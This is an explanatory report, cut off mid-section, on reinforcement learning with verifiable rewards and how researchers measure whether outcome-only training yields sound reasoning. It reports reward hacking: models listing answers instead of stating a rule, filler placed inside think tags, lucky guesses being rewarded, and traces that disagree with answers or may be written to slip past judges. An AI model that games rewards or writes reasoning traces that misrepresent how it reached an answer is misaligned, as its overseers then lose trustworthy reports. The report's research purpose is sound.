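# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what happens to reasoning when only the answer and the format are rewarded

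## What does an accuracy-and-format reward check?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers usually pretrain the model on trillions of tokens of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate selected example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

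In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying examples. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. A response is one complete output, which in a reasoning model consists of a reasoning trace (many papers say "chain of thought"), the text the model writes before answering, and a final answer.

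For open-ended requests, the reward usually comes from a second neural network trained on human preferences between answers. Mathematics and programming can use a simpler reward, because a program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

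The checking program scores the answer and often the layout around it, but not the reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's design is the standard example.

### The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports on two models. For R1-Zero, the purer experiment, the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. R1 went through several more stages, with example traces and some learned rewards. In R1-Zero's training, every question followed the same template, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who first thinks the problem through and then answers. The assistant must put its reasoning between think tags and its answer between answer tags. The template gives no advice on how to reason, such as checking one's work or trying a second method. The team constrained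 only the structure so that it could observe what training produced without such guidance.

The reward is a sum of two terms:

> Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward depends only on whether the final answer passes the check. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its answer in a specified form, for example inside a box, and a rule compares it with the known result. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code on predefined test cases. The format reward depends only on layout, in particular whether the model has enclosed its reasoning in think tags. In this report, outcome-only training means RLVR with these two rewards and no reward for the content of the reasoning.

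Guo and colleagues give the two terms equal weight, while some later designs give format a weight of only 0.1. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for good formatting, in a scheme presented as similar to DeepSeek's. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) weights accuracy 0.9 and format 0.1. Others, such as *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), still add two terms that are each 0 or 1. The weights matter when responses to the same question differ in format. Under the plain sum, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 1 point, and so does a right answer with missing tags, provided the checker can still find it. Under the 1.0 and 0.1 scheme, the wrong answer earns 0.1 and the right one earns 1.0.

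The checker often cannot find an answer that is in the wrong layout, so the accuracy term already rewards layout. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) relied on this and had no format term in its reward. A program extracted the text between the answer tags and gave 1 if it matched the key and 0 otherwise. The base model already produced the layout fairly often when prompted, and it quickly learned to do so reliably.

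### From a score to a change in the model

R1-Zero's training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It judges each response against other responses to the same question. At each step Guo and colleagues drew 32 questions and had the policy write 16 responses to each. The checker scored all 512. For each response the algorithm then computed an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group:

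> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, G is the number of responses in the group (16 for R1-Zero) and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for one with a negative advantage. The full objective also restrains changes to the policy in two ways, neither of which depends on whether a step of reasoning is valid. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by moving a response's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty was weak in R1-Zero because its coefficient was 0.001 and the team replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

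As Wang and colleagues point out, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. It therefore reinforces or discourages the opening remark, the key insight, the arithmetic slip and the final answer equally. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

### One question, four responses

Suppose the question asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210. The policy writes four responses, all with correct tags. If accuracy and format are each worth one point, the responses score as follows.

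| Reasoning trace | Final answer | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs 1 with 20, 2 with 19 and so on; ten pairs of 21 make 210 | 210 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| "These sums tend to end in zero, and 210 looks about right" | 210 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| The same ten pairs of 21, but swaps two digits when copying out the result | 201 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "Twenty is even, so double it" | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

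The mean reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which changes them to plus and minus 0.87 but keeps the same pattern.) Training therefore reinforces the lucky guess as much as the sound derivation, and punishes the near miss as much as the nonsense. The near miss is punished even though it contains the same pairing argument that earned a reward one row up. Lowering the format reward to 0.1 does not help, because the rewards become 1.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation again gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

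A lucky guess gets a larger advantage on a hard question than in an even split, and the largest on the questions the policy is least able to solve. Suppose only one of 16 responses is right, and it is a guess. Its advantage is about +3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26, however good its reasoning was.

The table shows only what the reward measures, not whether outcome-only training ends in guesswork. Guesses are wrong more often than derivations are, so over many thousands of questions the reward may favour sound reasoning, even though no single score does. Whether this effect is strong enough to prevent guesswork is a separate, partly empirical question.

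### Misspecified, faulty or hacked

The gap in the table is a case of reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward measures and what its designers want. The same reward code can be well specified for someone who wants only correct answers and misspecified for someone who wants valid derivations, or who wants to read the trace to learn why the model answered as it did. Gupta and Joshi make this point in their formal model of checker errors. They define an intended reward, usually correctness of the final answer, and observe that this is already a choice. If the intended reward should reflect valid reasoning, the checker is wrong to accept a correct answer reached through flawed steps.

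The checker in the table made no mistake, since 210 is correct and 201 is not, but a faulty checker misjudges the answer itself. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies includes many examples of checkers rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones. A string-matching program may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and in one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were equal in value to the key. In the same audit, one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Better software can fix errors like these, but even a flawless answer checker would still give the guess its 2 points.

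Reward hacking is something the policy does. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) defines it as exploiting weaknesses in the reward specification instead of solving the intended task. In its test case, a model must find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker looks only at whether the output gives the right labels, so a model can list them one by one and never state a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a benchmark of this kind, the worst of the RLVR-trained models did this on 74% of the hard tasks. The misspecified reward made this possible, and the models learned to exploit it. One lucky guess in a group of four is not yet hacking, but it would become hacking if the model learned to guess as a policy because guessing was rewarded.

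*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that when only the final answer is rewarded, guessing and then checking the guess is strictly better than giving up. A failed guess scores no lower than no attempt, and the objective doesn't distinguish a correct answer that was derived from one found by search. The logic holds as far as it goes, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis and names a controlled training experiment to test it as the natural next step.

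### Why DeepSeek left the trace alone

DeepSeek's team knew that its reward ignored the reasoning, and meant it to. Guo and colleagues give their reasons.

The researchers wanted the policy to be free to explore. They hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may hold a model back, because training on human-written traces limits it to what those traces contain, and the traces often leave out reflection and checking that the model could use. By this argument, rewarding a model for reasoning "properly" would bring back the same limit. The argument also changes the criticism that the reward is misspecified, since the researchers had no particular form of reasoning in mind that the reward failed to capture.

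DeepSeek also avoided scoring the trace with a neural reward model, because it had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. The first version of its paper put this more strongly, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a trace, and dropped them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to judge, and a model-based score of this kind "inevitably leads to reward hacking". "Inevitably" is too strong a conclusion to draw from an early attempt that failed, but DeepSeek did have related experience. In the last stage of training R1, the team used learned preference rewards for general requests only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked hacking.

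The remaining reason to avoid a neural reward model was that it needs retraining as the policy changes, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole system. A checking program takes very little computing power and always gives the same response the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also points out that because the reward is a known computation, developers can work out what they are pushing the model toward. The table of four responses is an example. Making an equivalent table for a neural reward model would require running the model.

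The design improved accuracy, which it was built to reward. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the team took the majority answer from many attempts. That was well above the average human competitor's score. In early 2025 this was startling for a model that had seen no example traces in fine-tuning, and it is the main reason so many groups copied the recipe. The responses also grew much longer during training, though the reward had no term for length. Some traces mixed English and Chinese, which did not lower their score, and DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language when it trained R1.

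Later descriptions sometimes overstate what the reward measures. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) presents RLVR as effective at encouraging "correct reasoning traces that lead to correct answers", and a few sentences later correctly notes that the traces are not evaluated. The traces behind the AIME figures may be sound, since good derivations are probably the most common way to get hard competition problems right, but the figures come from scoring only the answers.

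### What a format reward can secure

The format term is the only part of the reward that applies directly to the reasoning trace. It trains the model to put its reasoning between think tags and its answer in a separate place, but it does not ensure that the text between the think tags is reasoning. The separation lets a program find the answer, a product hide or show the reasoning, and a researcher study it. Guo and colleagues name interpretability and later analysis as the purpose.

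In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a reward modelled on DeepSeek's. Their first format rules were loose, and the model skipped the thinking section, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or guessed repeatedly. Sometimes it repeated the question or wrote filler such as "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. They then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, and gave a reward of +1 for a correct format and −1 for an incorrect one. They also list a requirement that the thinking contain genuine reasoning, but they checked the format with regular expressions, a pattern-matching tool that can count tags and catch known filler phrases but can't test whether an inference follows.

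The effect of rewarding format alone depends heavily on the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 to any response with something inside an answer box, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, gained 13.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, almost half the 29.1 points it gained when rewarded for correct answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the same format reward.

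Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. The model is much more accurate when it writes code. Format training made it do so more often, and when the researchers rewarded only well-formatted responses without Python, the gain disappeared. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes such gains to the model adapting to the prompt template and recalling benchmark problems it had already seen. On either account, the format reward brought out something the model had before training rather than teaching it mathematics.

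A small public experiment with a much weaker model had the opposite result. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school word problems and rewarded only the presence of the answer tags. The share of responses in the required format rose from 44% to 97% within 20 steps and finished at 100%. Accuracy, which the reward did not measure, fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, judged by the last number in each response. Most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, when responses still differed in format and training reinforced whatever happened to accompany the tags, whether or not the arithmetic was competent. Once every response had the tags, all advantages were zero, which explains why accuracy never recovered. This was a single run of a tiny model, so the size of the drop should not be generalised, but a drop should be considered possible in other runs.

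In one companion run, the author rewarded both accuracy and format, with weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. Format compliance rose from 39% to 84%, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%. In another, he rewarded only accuracy, using a lenient checker that accepted the right number anywhere in the response, and use of the tags fell from 39% to 6%. By contrast, the model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* learned the layout without a format reward because the checker looked only inside the tags.

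Where a checker looks for the answer can also distort measured results. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took four released pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and its RLVR-trained successor, and scored the same outputs twice. When scored with answer-reading programs copied from public code, the trained models showed large gains on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Scoring with a program that also recognised answers stated in ordinary text showed that 82% of those gains came from format, because the base models had already been giving many of the same answers outside the box. On free-form mathematics, where both models in a pair nearly always used the box, scoring only boxed answers produced almost no such effect. R1-Zero's gains on the AIME are therefore unlikely to have come mainly from format, though Lyu did not test that model.

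## What counts as good reasoning, and how is it measured?

Researchers who disagree about whether RLVR improves reasoning are often measuring different things. "Reasoning quality" covers at least six properties, and a trace can have some but not others.

- Validity: every step is correct and follows from the problem and the earlier steps.
- Agreement: the trace reaches the same conclusion as the final answer.
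- Sufficiency: a reader who sees only the trace could recover the answer.
- Causal use: the model's answer depends on the trace, so cutting or changing the trace would change the answer.
- Legibility: a person can follow the trace without much effort.
- Economy: the trace is no longer than the problem requires.

Take the question "What is 15% of 80, plus 7?", whose answer is 19, and some invented traces.

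| Trace | Final answer | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "10% of 80 is 8 and 5% is 4, so 15% is 12. 12 + 7 = 19." | 19 | Valid, sufficient and in agreement |
| "15% of 80 is 14. 14 + 7 = 21." | 21 | Sufficient and in agreement, but invalid |
| "15% of 80 is 12. 12 + 7 = 19." | 21 | Valid, but contradicts the answer |
| "Work out the percentage, then add the other number." | 19 | Nothing false, but insufficient |
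| "15% de 80 = zwölf, +7, neunzehn." | 19 | Valid, but hard for most people to follow |
| The first trace, then the same sum four more times | 19 | Valid, but wasteful |

The last column omits causal use because it is a fact about the model that can't be determined by reading the trace. If the model would have answered 19 with 98% probability before writing a trace, the first trace is valid but did not affect the answer. If the model would have answered 19 without a trace, but answers 21 because it wrote the second one, it used that trace even though the reasoning is wrong.

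### Validity

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives validity a strict definition. Each step sᵢ gets V(sᵢ) = 1 if it contains none of a list of error types, given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise. The solution is correct only if the product of these values is 1:

> Correctness = V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ)

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, a single bad step makes it zero, so long solutions often fail. If each step had an independent 98% chance of being right, a 30-step solution would pass about 55% of the time. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), human experts marked solutions to olympiad problems step by step. More than half of the steps from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The experts marked strictly, failing any step that built on an earlier mistake or relied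 on a result without enough support.

Those rules suit a finished proof, but a reasoning trace is closer to rough work. A model that tries a bad approach, notices and starts again would fail under the product rule, even if every step it finally relied on was sound. Anyone who applies the rule to traces has to decide whether abandoned attempts count.

Valid steps can also bypass the skill a problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The researchers class this as a shortcut because a local search replaced the number theory. That seems right if the aim is to measure mathematical skill, but someone who only wants justified answers should accept the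 solution, because a number has only one prime factorisation and the search therefore settles the answer.

### Causal use

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure causal use by cutting the trace short. They take a trace of T tokens, keep only the first k, and force the model to answer at once. The number pₖ is the probability it then gives to the answer it reached in the full response, and p_T is that probability after the whole trace. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between the two:

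> CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the model's eventual answer or anything else, so the divergence comes down to

> JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. (Natural logarithms would multiply every value by about 0.69.)

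Suppose for simplicity that a trace has four tokens.

| Invented case | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | CIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer becomes likely step by step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The model knows the answer from the start | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Filler, then a statement of the answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In the first case, the four divergences are 0.531, 0.531, 0.147 and 0, which average 0.30. In the second case, the answer hardly changes, so the trace had almost no effect on it.

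The third case scores highest even though most of its trace is filler. This is a weakness of CIR, which measures when the answer became likely but not what made it likely. Putting the answer later or padding the text before it raises the score. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between CIR and trace length in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Longer traces may contain more real reasoning, but either change could produce the same pattern.

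CIR also ignores whether the reasoning is valid, so an arithmetic slip that changes the answer counts as causally important. A low score is easier to interpret. It means the model would have given much the same answer after reading almost none of its trace. That may be harmless on an easy question, but it means the trace is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

### Sufficiency

For sufficiency, Yu and colleagues ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the trace and report where it leads. They first delete the answer wherever it appears word for word, which leaves a cleaned trace t′. The second model reads t′ twice, once with the question q and once without it, under instructions to follow the trace exactly and add no knowledge of its own. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) compares the two readings:

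> SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here ŷ is the answer the second model gets from the trace. The first trace in the arithmetic table should score 1, because "12 + 7" remains after the deletion and gives 19 with or without the question. "Work out the percentage, then add the other number" should score 0, because a reader can't get the answer from it without the question.

Yu and colleagues call SR a permissive measure because a trace can score 1 without containing every necessary step. SR also compares the two readings only with each other, so the trace that miscalculates 15% of 80 as 14 would score 1. Taken literally, the formula gives 1 when the second model finds no answer both times, so an implementation has to handle that case separately.

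The easiest way to inflate SR is to restate the question. A trace that opens by copying "What is 15% of 80, plus 7?" gives the second model all it needs to solve the problem itself. This matters most if SR becomes part of the reward, because training could then teach the policy to copy questions. Yu and colleagues therefore added a stricter version, SR–, which also removes paraphrases of the question before the second model sees the trace.

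Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader model produced scores that correlated at 0.97 with the original ones. The result therefore does not depend on one particular reader model, though both models come from OpenAI and may fill gaps in the same way.

Some traces fail on both CIR and SR. After RLVR on futoshiki, a number puzzle, a small Llama model wrote "reasoning process here" between its think tags, a phrase from the prompt template.

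There is less agreement on how to measure legibility and economy. Yu and colleagues had a language model check whether traces contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording, which gives a rough idea of legibility. Researchers usually measure economy by counting tokens, but this doesn't distinguish useful checks from pointless repetition.

### Agreement with the answer

To measure agreement, researchers usually employ a judge, a language model that they ask to grade a response or its reasoning. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, studied models that answer questions about images, with GPT-5 as the judge. The judge extracts the conclusion of the trace, extracts the final answer and decides whether they mean the same thing. The inconsistency rate is

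> Inconsistency rate = inconsistent responses / valid responses

where a valid response is one with a trace and an answer that the judge can evaluate.

The inconsistency rate depends heavily on how researchers count traces that reach no conclusion. Cao and colleagues count them as inconsistent. Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, 100 traces contradict their answers and another 150 reach no conclusion. The rate is 25% if both groups are counted and 10% if only the contradictions are. The smallest model in their study had an inconsistency rate of 100% on a set of visual puzzles, although it answered 51% of them correctly. It is unlikely that every trace argued for a different answer. Cao and colleagues note that small models may write incomplete or empty traces, which their measure also counts as inconsistent.

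The measured inconsistency rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Cao and colleagues report a rate of 15.8% for one 7-billion-parameter model on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images. But their breakdown of the same model's responses on the same benchmark puts 60.7% in the two inconsistent categories. The two calculations probably treat responses without an extractable answer differently.

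Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, use a similar judge, but it abstains when the model gives no valid answer, and abstentions do not count as inconsistent. Their rates and those of Cao and colleagues are therefore not directly comparable. They also combine agreement with accuracy in a single figure:

> Reliability-conditioned accuracy = accuracy − share of responses that are correct but inconsistent

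One RLVR-trained model had an accuracy of 53.6%, but in 6.2% of its responses the answer was correct and the reasoning trace disagreed with it, so its reliability was 47.4%. The name "reliability" overstates what the formula measures, because an invalid trace still counts in full if it leads to the correct answer and agrees with it.

Jia and colleagues inspected the judge's mistakes by hand and found two recurring kinds. In some multiple-choice questions, only the image showed what options A to D were. The judge could not see the image, so it could not match the object in the trace to the letter in the answer. In other cases, the model gave a provisional answer and later revised it with little explanation, and the judge used the provisional answer. Both kinds of mistake make the inconsistency rate too high.

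The option-shuffling test avoids the judge. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, keep the image or video and the trace fixed, shuffle the answer options and ask the model to answer again:

> Option-shuffling consistency = questions with the same answer before and after the shuffle / all questions

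When the answer options are shuffled, a trace that ends "so it is the red car" should still lead to the red car, but one that ends "so the answer is (C)" will lead to whatever option is now C. After supervised fine-tuning, one model ended its traces with a letter. On MMVU, a video benchmark, a judge found this model's traces consistent with its answers 82.3% of the time, but the model passed the shuffling test only 31.4% of the time.

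The low figure reflects a habit of naming letters more than bad reasoning. The test can also make the opposite error. The model still has the question and the image, so if it ignores its trace and recognises the answer directly, it will choose the same option both times and pass. The test works only for multiple-choice questions.

### Right answers with right reasoning

CoT-Pass@K combines validity with accuracy. It builds on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. If a model has written G responses to a question and C of them have the right answer, then

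> Pass@K = 1 − (number of ways to choose K from G − C) / (number of ways to choose K from G)

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure reasoning with CoT-Pass@K. It uses the Pass@K formula but replaces C, the number of responses with the right answer, with D, the number in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Suppose a model writes 16 responses, 4 of them have the right answer, and only 1 of those 4 has sound reasoning. Pass@4 is then 1 − 495/1820, or 73%, and CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 1365/1820, or 25%.

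The difference matters when a model can guess the answer. One of the paper's examples is a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place, but still got the correct answer, 480. With hundreds of attempts at each question, lucky answers like this can inflate Pass@K.

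CoT-Pass@K is only as good as the judge that decides D. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge and ran it three times on each trace. They report results under three rules, which accept a trace if any run approves it, if most do, or if all do. Requiring all three approvals would sharply reduce false acceptances if the judge's errors were independent. A judge that wrongly passes a flawed trace 30% of the time would then do so three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But all three runs use the same model, so if it regularly misses a certain kind of error, running it again helps little.

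Large values of K make this problem worse, because one wrongly accepted trace can be enough for a question to count as solved. If a question has ten correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, and the voting procedure accepts each with an independent probability of 10%, there is a 65% chance that it accepts at least one.

### How well judges detect flawed reasoning

A language model can fairly easily read off a solution's conclusion, but finding the error in a solution that ends in the right answer is much harder. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates under-critical mistakes, where a judge passes a flawed solution, from over-critical ones, where it rejects a sound one. Overall accuracy can hide the difference, since a judge that approves everything will score well if most solutions are good.

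Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges and process reward models on the 1,860 steps that their experts had marked. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A judge that approves every step would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 54.3%. Llama's score, combined with the other score reported for it, implies that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 10% of incorrect ones. These are 2025 models, and newer ones are probably better judges, but the solutions they check have also become more sophisticated.

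*Right Answer, Wrong Method* tests judges on shortcuts, which may contain no false step. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three leading models voted on the same solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, compared with about 65% if it had called every solution clean. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It found 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry. The expert labels are also an imperfect standard, because only one expert labelled each solution.

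Even so, the panel's overall shortcut rate of 32.4% was close to the experts' 35.2%, because its missed shortcuts and false alarms partly cancelled out. A judge can therefore estimate a rate quite well even if its verdicts on individual solutions, which a reward would depend on, are unreliable. The researchers treat all their measured shortcut rates as lower bounds, but whether they are depends on how common shortcuts are. With the same error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts if they made up less than about 30% of solutions. It flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false alarm rate must be lower there.

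Language-model judges are particularly weak at catching missing premises. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution needed a rule saying that two facts together imply a third. The model stated the two facts and drew the conclusion without citing the rule. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the rule themselves. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found similar leniency in the grading of real students' mathematics. Every judge it tested badly misgraded at least 26% of the solutions, and the errors suggested that the judges favored roughly correct work.

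The strongest case for judges comes from a system built to solve olympiad problems. According to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), its verifier seldom missed critical errors, and running it a few more times would very likely catch any it had missed. The system accepted a solution only if it passed five checks in a row. This rule will reject some sound solutions, which matters less in a system that can revise its work and try again than in a measurement of how often reasoning is valid, where false rejections would lower the measured rate.

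Training changes how a model writes, and the new style may be easier or harder for a judge to fault. The judge's error rate may therefore change during training, which would distort a comparison of the model before and after more than a constant error rate would. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a rise in CoT-Pass@K during training could also mean that the model has learned to write reasoning in which their judge cannot find an error.

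## Should rewarding correct answers produce sound reasoning anyway?

Over many questions, the reward may still favour sound reasoning, even though no single score can separate a derivation from a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in June 2025, and it is the strongest defence of outcome-only training. Its main premise is that, on a given question, responses with sound reasoning traces reach the right answer more often than those with unsound ones. In the 2026 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues call this the "logic prior" because they expect a model to acquire it in pretraining.

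### From success rates to advantages

Suppose that a share p of the policy's traces on some question are sound. Sound traces lead to the right answer with probability a, and unsound ones with probability b. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is

> m = pa + (1 − p)b

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group the mean is close to m, and the standard deviation is close to s = √(m(1 − m)), the value for any quantity that equals 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise. A sound trace earns a on average, so its expected advantage is (a − m)/s. For an unsound trace it is (b − m)/s. Substituting for m gives

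> Sound traces: (1 − p)(a − b)/s
>
> Unsound traces: −p(a − b)/s

If a is larger than b, sound traces have a positive expected advantage and unsound traces have a negative one, no matter how rare sound traces are at the start.

If p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.25, then m is 0.38, s is about 0.49, and the expected advantages are about +1.07 for sound traces and −0.27 for unsound ones. Unsound traces produce 53% of the right answers because they are more common, but the update still favours sound traces. If every sound trace succeeded and every unsound one failed, the expected advantages would be +2 and −0.5.

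Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound traces rises steadily. They also expect the gap between a and b to widen, because better reasoning on many questions raises a and removes the accidents that keep b up. The conclusion holds only if groups are large enough for stable averages and rewards vary at least a little within each group. The update must also generalise, so that reinforcing the sound traces the policy sampled makes other sound traces more likely.

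The same two lines of algebra show that any property that tends to accompany right answers should spread, not just soundness. Wen and colleagues themselves substitute "long" for "sound" and "short" for "unsound" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect sound reasoning only to the extent that soundness predicts right answers better than competing properties do.

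### What Wen and colleagues found

The experiments address a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that base models, given enough attempts, solve as many problems as their RLVR-trained successors. Yue and colleagues inferred that RLVR only helps a model find solutions in fewer attempts that it could already reach. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the correct answers base models produced only after many attempts were guesses. That is plausible for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program picking numbers at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

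They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had produced by training the base model in the style of R1-Zero on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. As K grew, the base model's Pass@K caught up with the trained model's and then overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a judge to accept the trace, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every K up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

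A lenient judge probably did not create that gap, because wrongly accepted traces should help the base model, which reached many correct answers by luck, at least as much as the trained one. The more serious worry is still that the trained model had learned to write flaws that this judge misses. Wen and colleagues read some of the disputed solutions and agreed with the judge about the critical errors. Their agreement supports the judge's rejections of the base model's solutions, but it is weaker evidence that the trained model's accepted solutions are sound.

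On other tests the advantage was small or absent. The base model could already solve most of MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, within a moderate number of attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no improvement. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B had no clear lead at large K over its starting model, which was already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The mathematical evidence that RLVR extends sound reasoning therefore comes from one pair of models and two years of one competition. In programming, two RLVR-trained models beat their predecessors at large K. Guessing a working program is much harder than guessing an integer, but this comparison did not include a check of the traces.

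Wen and colleagues also reran the DAPO training recipe and used the judge to check traces during training. Their run reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, short of the 50% originally reported. As the theorem predicts, the share of correct answers with an accepted trace rose from the earliest steps, and accuracy on the AIME, counting only answers with sound reasoning, improved within 20 steps.

Results from the end of the run fit Wen and colleagues' account less well. After 400 steps, the policy answered most of the fully optimised training questions correctly almost every time. Yet on the median question, the judge found fault with about 30% of the traces behind those correct answers, though some of these may be false alarms. Groups in which every response is right provide no training signal, so further training on answers alone could not remove the flaws. In the notation above, b had climbed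 to nearly 1 on these questions, although Wen and colleagues had expected it to fall. The first version of the paper also reports that, on hard questions, right answers became more common faster than sound reasoning did.

Wen and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from successive stages of training. Copies trained on later traces performed better, and the copy trained on the finished model's traces was about as accurate as the finished model. The improvement appeared even when they used only traces that the judge had rejected. Those traces may have contained minor slips in otherwise good arguments, or text may be useful for training without being valid. Either way, this test measures the quality of reasoning by how useful the traces are for training.

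Yu and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' paper, but say in their own title that there is no guarantee. The two papers are compatible because Yu and colleagues measure causal use and sufficiency, while Wen and colleagues measure validity. A model could write a valid derivation of an answer it had already chosen.

### When a shortcut beats the sound method

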